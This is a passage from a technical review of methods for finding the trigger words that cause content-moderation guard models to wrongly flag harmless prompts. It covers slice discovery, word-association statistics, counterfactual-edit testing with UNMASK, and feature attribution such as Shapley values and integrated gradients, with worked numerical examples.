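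Yu and colleagues have more encouraging results. They link each text to its ten nearest neighbours and count the links that stay inside a proposed slice. The average per member is the slice's manifold compactness. It can be high even if the slice has a long or curved shape that Spotlight's ball wouldn't fit. Their algorithm, MCSD, gives each text a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn,

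where qᵢⱼ is 1 if text j is among the ten nearest neighbours of text i and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards errors and the second rewards compactness, with λ setting the balance. The limit α is the largest share of the n texts that the slice may take up.

The team trained a BERT classifier on CivilComments, another set of online comments, and searched the toxic and non-toxic comments separately. They chose slices using one set of comments and measured their error rates on a fresh set.

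| Slice found by | Misses among toxic comments | Over-blocking among non-toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| (all comments) | 38.8% | 9.1% |
| Domino | 43.9% | 12.1% |
| Spotlight | 51.4% | 9.0% |
| MCSD | 74.8% | 39.2% |

MCSD clearly found a failure slice. For over-blocking, the error that most documented triggers cause, the model did no worse on Spotlight's slice than on the average comment, and only 3 points worse on Domino's.

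To describe the slice of toxic comments, Yu and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten comments from it and ten toxic comments from the whole dataset, and asked for the main difference. ChatGPT's answer was that the slice contained detailed historical and ethical discussion in defence of marginalised groups. After checking, the team concluded that the classifier tends to pass toxic comments that are positive about minorities. They may well be right, but ten comments is a small sample, and one of them just mocks a politician's intelligence. The description also gives only a theme and an attitude, so someone looking for triggers would still have to work out which words, if any, made the classifier pass these comments.

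### Asking an annotator to confirm

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) involve a person earlier. An annotator labels whether a comment belongs to the slice, a small classifier learns from these labels, and the annotator then labels the comment the classifier is least certain about. The team tested this on Jigsaw comments, using internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B as embeddings.

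Identity slices, such as comments that mention women or Christians, took only a few hundred answers to learn. The "disagree" and "sad" slices, which are based on readers' reactions, barely improved with fewer than 1,000 answers in the same set-up. A small neural network did better on "disagree", reaching 85.8% accuracy with 250 answers out of a possible 12,504, but it needed careful tuning. Accuracy can overstate how well a method works here, because if 80% of comments are outside a slice, a classifier that always answers "no" is 80% accurate.

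Zhang and colleagues suggest that identity slices are easier because their members share vocabulary. Comments that readers disagree with needn't have any words in common. If they are right, lexical triggers should be easier too, because their slices share a word by definition, but a text search would find all the prompts containing "kill" without any annotator. Realising that "kill" is the word to search for is harder, and the experiments don't test this because people had defined and named all the slices beforehand.

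### Why a cluster rarely isolates a word

An embedding mostly reflects what a text is about, which one word seldom changes much. Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, proves a version of this for a simplified model of language, in which each document is a mixture of topics and each topic has its own word frequencies. If a document's embedding is the average of its words' embeddings, a cluster is a set of documents with similar mixtures of topics. Two words that occur in the same topics in the same proportions get identical embeddings.

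If "kill" and "terminate" were such a pair in a collection of programming questions, swapping one for the other would not change a question's embedding, even if it reversed the guard's verdict. Modern embedding models also take account of word order and context, so the theory doesn't describe them exactly.

Hua and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, though. They compared the full version of Edisa with one that used only the embeddings. On six datasets, they looked for surface and grammatical features linked to errors, such as negation. The embeddings-only version found about a third of these features on average, while the full version found nearly two thirds. On the Jigsaw comments, the features were the genders, races and religions mentioned, which are close to topics. The embeddings-only version found 94% of these, slightly more than the full version's 92%.

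Suppose the words "kill", "shoot" and "attack" are triggers for a guard, which flags 60% of harmless prompts that contain any of them and about 2% of other harmless prompts. An investigator groups 1,000 harmless prompts by topic into four clusters of 250. Each cell gives the number of flagged prompts and the total.

| Cluster | "kill" | "shoot" | "attack" | None of these | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
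| Computing | 12 of 20 | – | 6 of 10 | 4 of 220 | 22 (8.8%) |
| Gardening | 9 of 15 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 215 | 25 (10.0%) |
| Sport and games | 6 of 10 | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 4 of 200 | 34 (13.6%) |
| Film and photography | 3 of 5 | 12 of 20 | – | 5 of 225 | 20 (8.0%) |
| All | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 24 of 40 | 17 of 860 | 101 (10.1%) |

The worst cluster, sport and games, has a false-positive rate less than 5 points above that of the other three combined. By the 10-point margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, no cluster is a failure slice. Yet the false-positive rate is 60% for prompts with "kill", compared with 7.5% for the rest. The false positives for "kill" are spread across all four clusters, and each cluster contains at least two triggers.

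Domino would do better, because it would tend to separate the 101 false alarms from the correct verdicts, but it would still divide the false alarms by topic. Counting words across all the false alarms together works better. "Kill" occurs in 30% of the false alarms and 5% of all the prompts, and the other two triggers stand out just as clearly.

Clusters are more useful for finding over-blocking when the wrongly flagged prompts share a subject. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open guard model, distinguishes two kinds of harmless prompts that guards flag. Some are close to a forbidden topic, such as questions about defensive cybersecurity. Others are ordinary prompts with a misleading surface feature, such as an alarming word used innocently. The first kind should cluster well because the prompts share a subject. The second kind may be harder to group because the prompts can be about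 anything.

Several newer methods try to group errors by something other than topic. *ProbeLLM* (2026) adds the model's output and a checker's assessment to the text before computing the embedding, so errors with similar outputs are grouped together. This makes sense for chatbots, which can be wrong in many ways, but most guards output little more than a label, which is the same for every false alarm. ProbeLLM's approach might help with guards that write out their reasoning. *CB-SLICE* (2026) works on classifiers that predict named concepts before the final label. It uses a descendant of Domino's mixture model to group errors by which concepts were wrong, but guards rarely predict concepts this way.

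Language models can also do the grouping. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) instructs a model to group failures by their underlying mechanism and not by surface wording. This is sensible for most purposes but bad for finding trigger words, because there the wording is the mechanism. A model following this instruction might well name a group "overreacts to violent language", which would be correct but would omit the words that trigger the errors.

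*FailureAtlas* (2025) describes a shift toward tagging each input with attributes first and then looking for tags with high error rates. If the tags include individual words, this approach can find a word that triggers errors even when those errors are spread across topics. Other methods start with a written description of a slice, or group errors by the training examples that influenced them.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a kind of automatic tagging in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's activations into many thousands of features, most of which correspond to a concept that a person can name. An investigator can then cluster examples using only the features related to, say, tone. The team also searched the training data of the chatbot Tülu 3 for odd correlations, and found that maths problems in a certain format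 made it write "I hope it is correct".

This is much closer to finding a trigger, and it came from looking for pairs of features that occur together, not from clustering. A drawback for content moderation is that the autoencoder has 65,536 features but only 61,521 descriptions, possibly because its developer, Goodfire, removed many of the features related to harm.

### Few errors and disputed labels

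A good guard makes few errors, so the groups that slice discovery sorts them into can be small. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) examines the mistakes of AGrail, a guard that checks the steps of AI agents. One group consists of 15 harmless diagnostic commands that AGrail flagged because of risky-looking terms such as "logs" and "errors". Another has only three cases. Fifteen similar errors justify writing more test commands with those terms, but three could easily be a coincidence.

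The groups in that analysis also overlap, since a command can go wrong for two reasons at once. Edisa puts each text into a single slice, which Hua and colleagues list as a limitation. A prompt with two triggers would count as evidence for only one trigger.

The remedy for too few errors is more labelled text. Hua and colleagues found that Edisa generally improved with more labelled data, and got much worse when it had fewer labelled texts to learn from than texts to search. They recommend having at least twice as many texts to learn from as texts to search. If a guard has a 2% false-positive rate, an investigator who wants 200 false alarms needs about 10,000 harmless prompts. Someone also has to confirm that all of those prompts, or at least the flagged ones, are harmless.

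Wrong labels cause a different problem by making correct verdicts look like errors. D'Eon and colleagues found that almost all the Amazon reviews with the highest losses were mislabelled. One customer called a CD "a waste of money" but gave it four or five stars. Spotlight largely avoided these reviews because they were scattered. Searching for compact regions therefore gives some protection against random labelling mistakes, unlike simply reading the worst errors.

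Grouping errors by similarity does not protect against systematic disagreement between a dataset's labels and the guard's policy. If the dataset's policy forbids questions about recreational drugs and the guard's policy allows them, those questions will form a compact, coherent group with a high error rate, and every tool described here would probably return it. In the public part of Domino's benchmark, Yu and colleagues' method recovered slices with corrupted labels about as well as rare slices, with a precision of about 61% for both. The output doesn't distinguish a group that the guard misjudges from one that the annotators mislabelled, so someone who knows the guard's policy should relabel a sample from each group before anyone calls it a failure slice.

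Finding no bad cluster is also weak evidence that a model has no systematic errors. d'Eon and colleagues point out that Spotlight can show that such errors exist but can't rule them out, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that Domino could give users a false sense of security. The risk is greater than usual with lexical triggers, since a guard could have all three triggers from the example above and still show no bad cluster.

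## Mining word patterns and testing them with edited text

The simplest way to find triggers whose errors are spread over many topics is to count how often each word occurs with each label in the training data. If the developer has not released those data, an investigator can use a public dataset with similar labels. The counts show only which words are associated with which labels, so the investigator then has to test the suspect words with counterfactual edits.

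### Three ways to score a word

Suppose a dataset has 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful prompts. "Kill" occurs in 200 prompts, 160 of them harmful, and "write" occurs in 2,000, 1,400 of them harmful. The choice of statistic determines which word has the stronger link to harm.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how common a label is among texts with the word and among all texts:

PMI(w, l) = log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ],

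where w is the word and l is the label. Half of all the prompts are harmful, compared with 80% of those with "kill" and 70% of those with "write", so "kill" has the higher PMI.

PMI overrates rare words. A word that occurs in three prompts, all harmful, gets the highest PMI possible in this dataset. But even if the word has no connection to harm, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three prompts are harmful. Among 8,000 such words, about 1,000 will get the top score by luck.

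Local mutual information (LMI) deals with this by multiplying PMI by the share of texts that have both the word and the label:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · PMI(w, l).

The odds ratio divides the odds of harm among prompts with the word by the odds among prompts without it. For "kill", the odds are 160 to 40 with the word and 4,840 to 4,960 without it, which gives a ratio of 4.1. The table uses natural logarithms.

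| Word | Prompts | Harmful | PMI | LMI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kill" | 200 | 160 | 0.47 | 0.0075 | 4.1 |
| "write" | 2,000 | 1,400 | 0.34 | 0.047 | 2.9 |
| a rare word | 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.0002 | infinite |

LMI ranks "write" far above "kill", while the odds ratio ranks "kill" higher. Both rankings are useful, because a word with a high LMI could affect many prompts, and a word with a high odds ratio is a strong sign of harm in the prompts where it occurs. Tasawong and colleagues ranked WildGuard's words by LMI, which is partly why "of" is on their list.

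In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) used LMI on FEVER, a dataset of claims that a model has to check against evidence. Among the two-word phrases linked to refuted claims, LMI ranked "to be" above "unable to" because "to be" is more common, although evidence refutes only 50% of the claims with "to be" and 88% of those with "unable to". The team also trained a classifier on the claims alone, without any evidence. It was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer, so many of the labels could be predicted from wording alone.

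### Counting errors instead of labels

The same statistics apply to a guard's mistakes. In the earlier example with 1,000 harmless prompts, the guard flagged 30 of the 50 prompts that contained "kill" and 71 of the other 950, an odds ratio of 18.6.

*Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to combinations of words. Its tool, PREMISE, searches for those that separate a classifier's errors from its correct predictions. For example, a guard might usually handle "bomb" correctly but fail when "bath" is nearby, which a count of single words would miss.

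The number of possible combinations is enormous, and many of them overlap. PREMISE therefore uses the minimum description length principle, which favours the set of patterns that gives the shortest combined description of the patterns and the data. A redundant pattern makes the description longer, so the algorithm leaves it out. Hedderich and colleagues report that PREMISE recovered known patterns even from very unbalanced data, which matters because a good guard makes far fewer errors than correct decisions. Their case studies cover answering questions about images and recognising names in text, not moderation.

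Editing a text to remove only "kill" or only "frozen" can show which word triggers the failure, which counting can't do if the two always occur together.

### Telling triggers from real evidence of harm

A strong link between a word and a label may also be appropriate. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) describes a test that deletes a word from each text with a given label and measures how much less confident a trained model becomes in that label. If the probability of the correct label drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the model has lost log₂(0.9/0.6), or 0.58 bits. On a set of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, deleting racial and homophobic slurs caused the largest losses for the hate speech label. The classifier clearly uses these words, which is appropriate in most cases.

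Pezeshkpour and colleagues dealt with this by excluding words in a hate-speech lexicon when they searched the same tweets for suspect words. PMI ranked "trash", "is", "the" and the full stop highly. But a lexicon is a crude filter, because it has to list every word that is real evidence of hate speech.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, try to separate genuine cue words from spurious ones automatically. For each sentence with a suspect word, they search the data for the most similar context with a different word in its place, then compare the two labels. If "he is an idiot" is toxic and "he is an engineer" is not, the pair suggests that "idiot" matters. If sentences that differ mainly in a film director's name usually have the same label, the name is probably a false cue. A small classifier, trained on words that people have marked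 as genuine or spurious, judges each word from the average difference in labels and measures of how close the matches are.

With only 113 hand-labelled words for Wikipedia comments and 117 for tweets, this classifier scored a genuine word above a spurious one 82% of the time on the comments and 69% on the tweets. However, it makes one decision per word, and many triggers are genuine evidence only in some sentences. Neither label is right for every use of "kill", for example. Replacing it with "call" turns a threat into a harmless remark, while replacing it with "close" in a question about software leaves the label unchanged.

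The method in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) doesn't require marked words. It lists the words whose internal representations are closest to that of a suspect word, before and after the model learns the moderation task. Before training, the nearest neighbours of "Canada" were other countries. After training on online comments, they were insults, presumably because 94% of the training comments that mentioned Canada were toxic. A word's score is the average change in predicted toxicity between its 100 nearest neighbours before training and its 100 nearest afterwards.

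By majority vote, three human annotators judged 5 of the 10 top-scoring words for the comments to be spurious, and 43% of the top 50. That is a fair result for a list that takes so little effort to make, but about half the flagged words are false alarms. The method requires the model's weights from before and after training, which are often public even when the training data aren't. Chew and colleagues tested it on much smaller models than today's guard models.

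### How UNMASK turns a suspicion into a test

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate the whole process, from proposing patterns to checking whether a classifier relies on them. They first give GPT-4o batches of 40 training texts without their labels and ask for up to five surface patterns per batch. GPT-4o writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. One rule for film reviews returns true if the review contains "stupid", "crap", "sucks" or "terrible".

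Writing the patterns as code makes the checks repeatable. Ravuru and Srivastava asked another language model, Qwen3-32B, to judge whether texts contained certain surface patterns. It agreed with the code 94% of the time overall, but only 85% of the time for patterns with two conditions.

Many of the proposed rules are faulty or redundant. Qwen3-32B checks whether each rule works as described, and GPT-4o repairs those that don't. The pipeline also merges rules that have similar descriptions and match mostly the same texts. On CivilComments, these steps reduced 1,695 proposed rules to 223.

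The statistical filter then runs every rule on 5,000 labelled texts and sets 30% of them aside. On the other 70%, Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a link at least as strong between the rule and the label would arise by chance. With hundreds of rules, some will pass the test by luck, so the pipeline applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. A rule must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and the link must hold in the texts set aside. The pipeline then ranks the surviving rules by the average of three numbers: the rescaled logarithm of the odds ratio, the share of the label's texts that the rule matches, and the share of matching texts that have the label.

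This ranking is a compromise between the odds ratio and LMI. If the candidates' odds ratios range from 1.5 to 10, "kill" in the example above scores 0.45 and "write" scores 0.44. The ten best rules are then tested against the classifier.

A quick screen uses texts that contain the pattern but don't have the label it usually goes with. In the example, these are the 40 harmless prompts with "kill". If the guard flags them significantly more often than harmless prompts without the word, the rule passes. The screen requires no new text, but it wasn't selective. All ten rules passed on CivilComments, and all ten passed on a second task, including one that later failed the edit test.

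The final stage is the counterfactual edit. GPT-4o rewrites a text to remove the pattern with as few other changes as possible. The rule's own code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without knowing the original label. If the two labels differ, GPT-4o tries again. For each accepted pair, the shift is

Δp = p(l | edited text) − p(l | original text),

where p is the classifier's probability for the label that goes with the pattern. Suppose a guard gives "How do I kill a frozen program?" a 0.62 probability of harm and the same question with "close" a probability of 0.27. The shift is −35 percentage points. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if the average shift is a drop of more than 3 points and a paired t-test makes chance an unlikely explanation (p < 0.01).

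Comparing each text with its rewrite removes most of the differences that make ordinary comparisons unreliable, such as topic and length, but the result still depends on the quality of the rewrites. A graduate student checked 100 accepted rewrites and found that 94 kept the correct label, including 49 of the 50 from CivilComments.

GPT-4o's instructions also forbid replacing the pattern with a synonym that the rule doesn't list. This makes sense for a broad pattern such as negation, because changing "cannot" to "is unable to" keeps the negation. When the trigger is a specific word, a synonym is often the better test. If replacing "kill" with "terminate" changes the verdict, the guard is reacting to the word, but if only a complete rephrasing changes it, the guard may be reacting to the idea.

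### Results on online comments

CivilComments has labels for eight identities that comments mention, but UNMASK doesn't use them. Six of its ten rules still contained identity terms, which together covered all of the identities except "male" and "female". A seventh rule matched terms such as "racism" and "sexism". The table shows the average change in predicted toxicity, in percentage points, for some of the rules. BERT and RoBERTa are widely used small language models.

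| Pattern removed | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | −52.1 | −51.0 |
| Sexual orientation terms | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections | −24.3 | −28.4 |
| Insults such as "idiot" | −66.8 | −65.6 |

All ten rules passed the test on both models. For comparison, Ravuru and Srivastava took the ten words most strongly linked to toxicity by PMI. All ten words were insults, and none named any of the eight identities. This is expected because identity terms also appear in many harmless comments, which makes their link to toxicity weaker than that of insults.

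The result for insults is harder to interpret. An insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so a classifier that ignored "idiot" would be less accurate. An edited comment can also keep its toxic label while becoming much milder, in which case a good classifier's confidence should fall too. The edit test therefore shows that the two models respond to insults, but it doesn't show that this response is an error.

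### When the edit test finds nothing

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same procedure on two sets of film reviews, where they expected the edit test to find nothing. The statistical filter picked out words such as "terrible" and "superb", with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of the rules matched enough reviews to test. None passed, and the average shift was below 1 point.

Their explanation is that sentiment words express exactly what the task measures, so the classifier isn't using them as a shortcut. This doesn't fit the CivilComments results, because insults are just as much a part of what a toxicity classifier measures, and removing them caused the largest shift. Length might explain some of the difference, since the reviews in one set average 231 words and a bad review that long remains obviously bad without "terrible". But the other set consists of sentences of about 19 words,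 and it showed no effect either. The film review results do show that the edit test can reject a pattern with a strong statistical link, though they come from one training run of one model.

In natural language inference, where a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, although both had learned from the same data. One pattern, which often goes with a contradiction, combines "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the first sentence with "no" or "none" in the second. Removing it lowered BERT's probability of a contradiction by 6.8 points on average but had almost no effect on RoBERTa (t = −0.11). So even if one guard relies on a word, an investigator can't assume that another guard trained on the same data does too.

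Some of the other negative results are weaker than they look. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, "always" or "every" followed by "never" or "no", failed on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava present this as proof that a strong association doesn't guarantee reliance, but the average shift was −7.4 points, about the same as for several patterns that passed. The difference is that this test had only 27 pairs of texts, compared with 421 for general negation. By the paper's own calculation, a test that small had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

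### Using the patterns to retrain

The rules can also sort training data into groups for retraining. Ravuru and Srivastava used nine of their ten rules to assemble a balanced set of comments with and without each pattern, and retrained only BERT's last layer on it. They measured worst-group accuracy over 16 groups, the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of the eight identities. It rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier work using hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%. The two results are best read as a tie, since UNMASK's three training runs had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, but UNMASK did not need hand-labelled identities. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7% to 72.1%.

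The next table compares different ways of finding the patterns, all followed by the same retraining of BERT.

| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Top ten words by PMI | 64.8% (± 6.9) | 90.4% |
| PMI words after UNMASK's statistical filter | 68.2% (± 0.9) | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o's proposals without the filter | 65.1% (± 4.2) | 89.7% |
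| UNMASK | 71.8% (± 1.9) | 91.0% |

Ordinary word counts were enough to get half the gain from 59.0% to 71.8%, and word counts with a good filter were enough to get nearly three quarters. The edit test contributed little. Dropping the interjection rule, the only one that failed when BERT was tested on text with just that rule's pattern removed, raised the result from 70.7% to 71.8%, which is within the variation between runs.

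Simple word counts worked better than UNMASK's patterns with another repair method, product of experts, which pairs the classifier with a small model that is given only the suspect patterns, so that the classifier is less likely to learn them. Worst-group accuracy was 69.3% with the PMI words and 66.0% with UNMASK's patterns. Compared with the average of the three simpler sources, UNMASK's patterns made BERT more accurate on non-toxic comments about all eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, and less accurate on toxic comments about all eight, by up to 5.9 points. BERT therefore blocked fewer non-toxic comments but missed more toxic ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on which error is worse for the operator, and worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show this trade-off.

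Making a classifier rely less on a pattern doesn't necessarily make it better. On natural language inference, retraining BERT's last layer reduced the average shift in the edit test by 62%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. Anyone who repairs a guard this way should remeasure its errors as well as its response to the edits.

### Where the edit test can mislead

When a text matches several rules, UNMASK normally removes all the patterns at once and credits each rule with the whole shift. Suppose "kill" and "attack" each add 1.5 to the gap between a guard's scores for "unsafe" and "safe", and that the gap would be −1 without them. The guard then gives a prompt with both words a 0.88 probability of harm. Removing either word alone lowers that probability by 26 percentage points, and removing both lowers it by 61, so UNMASK would credit each rule with 61.

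The shifts in the table of comment patterns are therefore upper limits on each pattern's own effect. Several of the identity rules share terms such as "black" and "white", which probably helps explain why their shifts are so similar. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a stricter test that removes one pattern and leaves the others, and nine of the ten rules passed it on BERT. That test is better suited to ranking triggers by strength.

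Measuring the shift as a probability also understates a word's effect when the guard is very confident. If the gap is 6, removing a word that adds 1.5 to it lowers the probability of harm only from 0.998 to 0.989. That is less than the 3-point minimum, so the word would fail the test, even though it would flip the verdict on a borderline prompt. The change in the gap would be a better measure for an overconfident guard such as WildGuard.

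The choice of texts to edit also matters. The natural language inference tests used texts whose correct label was the one associated with the pattern. The equivalent test for a guard would remove "kill" from harmful prompts, but studying over-blocking would require editing harmless prompts.

UNMASK also can't find patterns that can't be written as rules, such as a topic, a style or an implied meaning. A list of phrases can sometimes approximate a broader pattern. In the safety part of RewardBench 2, a collection of chatbot answers with human preferences, a rule for words such as "sorry" had an odds ratio of 25.5 for the preferred answer. But such a list would still miss part of WildGuard's refusal trigger, which depends more on meaning than on specific words.

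BERT and RoBERTa are far smaller than most current guards. Ravuru and Srivastava chose them because earlier research had established which shortcuts they use, so the results could be checked against it. The edit test only requires a guard's scores, so it can also be run on larger guards. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B cost less than $10 for a full run on natural language inference. WildGuard, whose training data are public, would be a good candidate for the test.

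### Describing errors in prose

*DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024), an older tool from Srivastava's group, describes errors in sentences instead of code. It clusters texts by meaning and selects the clusters with above-average error rates. One language model describes what the texts in a cluster have in common. A second model checks the description against texts inside and outside the cluster, and the first model revises it. The process stops when the description fits more than 80% of the texts inside and less than 20% of those outside, or after five rounds.

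That standard is looser than it sounds. If a cluster contains 5% of the data, a description that barely qualifies will match 4% of all texts correctly and another 19% by mistake, so only about one in six of its matches would come from the cluster. This could be good enough for writing new training examples, but it would be a poor filter for finding the same failures in a guard's traffic.

Menon and Srivastava tested DISCERN on question types, news topics and the sentiment of tweets about COVID-19, not on moderation. For each task, they had a language model write 1,000 new training examples based on the descriptions. On news topics, this raised a small classifier's accuracy from 75.8% to 83.4%, compared with 80.7% when the language model was given sample texts instead of a description and 80.8% when it was given keywords. On the other two tasks, descriptions beat sample texts by about 1 point,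 and on the tweets, keywords worked slightly better than DISCERN.

The descriptions also helped people judge whether new texts belonged to an error-prone cluster. In a study with 24 participants, those who read a description were correct 79% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw sample texts.

Prose can describe topics and styles that a rule can't capture. But DISCERN clusters texts by meaning, so its descriptions are more likely to name a topic than a trigger word. For example, it described one group of misclassified news articles as debating legal and regulatory issues in the internet and technology sectors.

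## Scoring the words of an input

Pattern mining looks for words that recur across many texts, while feature attribution starts from a single verdict and scores each word of the input by its estimated contribution. Combining the scores from many wrongly flagged texts produces a list of possible triggers, which can include words that nobody thought to suspect. The investigator still has to check the list with counterfactual edits, because different attribution methods can give different scores for the same verdict.

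### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest method is to delete a word, run the guard again and record how far the score falls. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) uses this method to find the words that make chatbots refuse harmless requests. A variant, masking, replaces the word with a placeholder. Both require only queries to the guard, one for the original text and one for each word.

Suppose someone asks a harmless question about a video game, "Best attack to kill the dragon?", and either "attack" or "kill" alone is enough for the guard to flag it. The invented numbers below show the gap between the guard's scores for "unsafe" and "safe", and the resulting probability of harm.

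| Words deleted | Gap | Probability of harm | Fall in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 | 0.88 | |
| "Best" | 1.9 | 0.87 | 0.1 |
| "attack" | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.2 |
| "to" | 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.4 |
| "kill" | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.3 |
| "the" | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.0 |
| "dragon" | 2.8 | 0.94 | −0.8 |
| "attack" and "kill" | −1.5 | 0.18 | 3.5 |

Deleting either trigger alone barely lowers the gap, because the other trigger keeps it high. The word "to" scores highest, perhaps only because deleting it leaves the ungrammatical "Best attack kill the dragon?" Deleting both triggers reverses the verdict, but an investigator who removes one word at a time would miss this. Testing every pair of words takes 15 queries for this prompt and 4,950 for a prompt of a hundred words.

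Shapley values, which *Beyond Over-Refusal* also uses, handle redundant words better. A word's Shapley value is the average change in score from adding it, over every order in which the words could be added. With the other four words left in place, "attack" raises the gap by 3.2 if it comes before "kill" and by 0.2 if it comes after, so its value is 1.7. The value for "kill" is 1.8, and the two add up to the full 3.5. An exact calculation for the whole prompt would need all 64 subsets of its words. Thirty words have over a billion subsets, so software has to estimate the values from a sample of them.

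### Gradients

Anyone who has the guard's weights can score all the words at once. Each word enters the network as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The gradient for each number is the rate at which the guard's score would change if that number changed slightly. The word's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its gradient.

The drawback is that a gradient describes only tiny changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function

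f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x),

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though it is the only reason that the output is 1 and not 0.

A confident guard's probability of harm is also nearly flat. Scoring the gap instead fixes this, as it does for counterfactual edits, but it doesn't help with redundant triggers, because the gap hardly depends on "kill" while "attack" is present.

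### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to add up the gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of any words, and runs in a straight line to the real input x. For the i-th number in the input, the integrated gradient is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα,

where F is the model's score and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is ½, the distance is 2, and x gets a score of 1, as it should.

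That result is an instance of completeness, the property that the scores always add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′).

A simplified score for two redundant triggers, "attack" and "kill", is F = min(1, a + k), where a and k each go from 0 to 1 as the corresponding word is added. When both words are present, deleting either one leaves F unchanged, and both gradients are zero, but integrated gradients assign each word a score of ½.

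Completeness fixes the sum of the word scores but not how it is divided among the words. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally, and they concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. Later variants of integrated gradients follow curved paths, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that these also satisfy completeness. An investigator can at least run two methods and see where they disagree. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies both Shapley values and integrated gradients to a classifier of harmful content.

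Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct one, although a translation model needed up to 1,000. If the scores don't add up to the total that completeness requires, the sum needs more points.

For text, the team recommends a baseline of all-zero embeddings, and advises checking that the model's score there is close to zero. If a guard's gap is already 1.5 at the baseline and 2.0 for the full prompt, the word scores add up to only 0.5 and explain little about why the guard flagged the prompt. Many guards also take a policy and instructions as input. Blanking those too would mix their effect with that of the user's words, so it makes sense to leave them in place, as the team did with the start and end markers when it blanked sentences for the translation model.

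Integrated gradients have exposed odd triggers before. In a model that predicted what kind of answer a question called for, Sundararajan and colleagues found that the name "charles" counted as a sign of a yes/no question. They also point out that a strange score can come from a flaw in either the model or the attribution method, and that it is hard to tell which from experiments on ordinary data. Planted triggers make this easier because we know in advance which words form the trigger.

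### From single verdicts to a list of triggers

To find words that trigger over-blocking, an investigator can average each word's score over the harmless texts that the guard flagged. The investigator first needs to check that these texts really are harmless. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its guard wrongly flagged figurative uses of "charge", "punish" and "burn it down", but also that many of its apparent false positives arguably deserved a flag. Including such prompts in the average would make words that are real evidence of harm look like triggers for over-blocking.

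Using only flagged texts also exaggerates the scores. Suppose "kill" adds 3 to the gap in half of the harmless texts that contain it and nothing in the other half. If the guard flags only the first half, the average over flagged texts is 3, while the average over all harmless texts containing the word is 1.5. Scoring some of the harmless texts that passed would reveal the difference.

The next step is to correct for how common each word is, and researchers have done this in opposite directions. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) penalises common words by dividing each word's integrated gradient by its frequency in English. A word that makes up 1% of ordinary text then needs an integrated gradient 100 times as large as that of a word that makes up 0.01% to rank equally. This moves content words up the ranking, but it would push a trigger like "of", which is on WildGuard's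 list of harm-linked words, far down the ranking.

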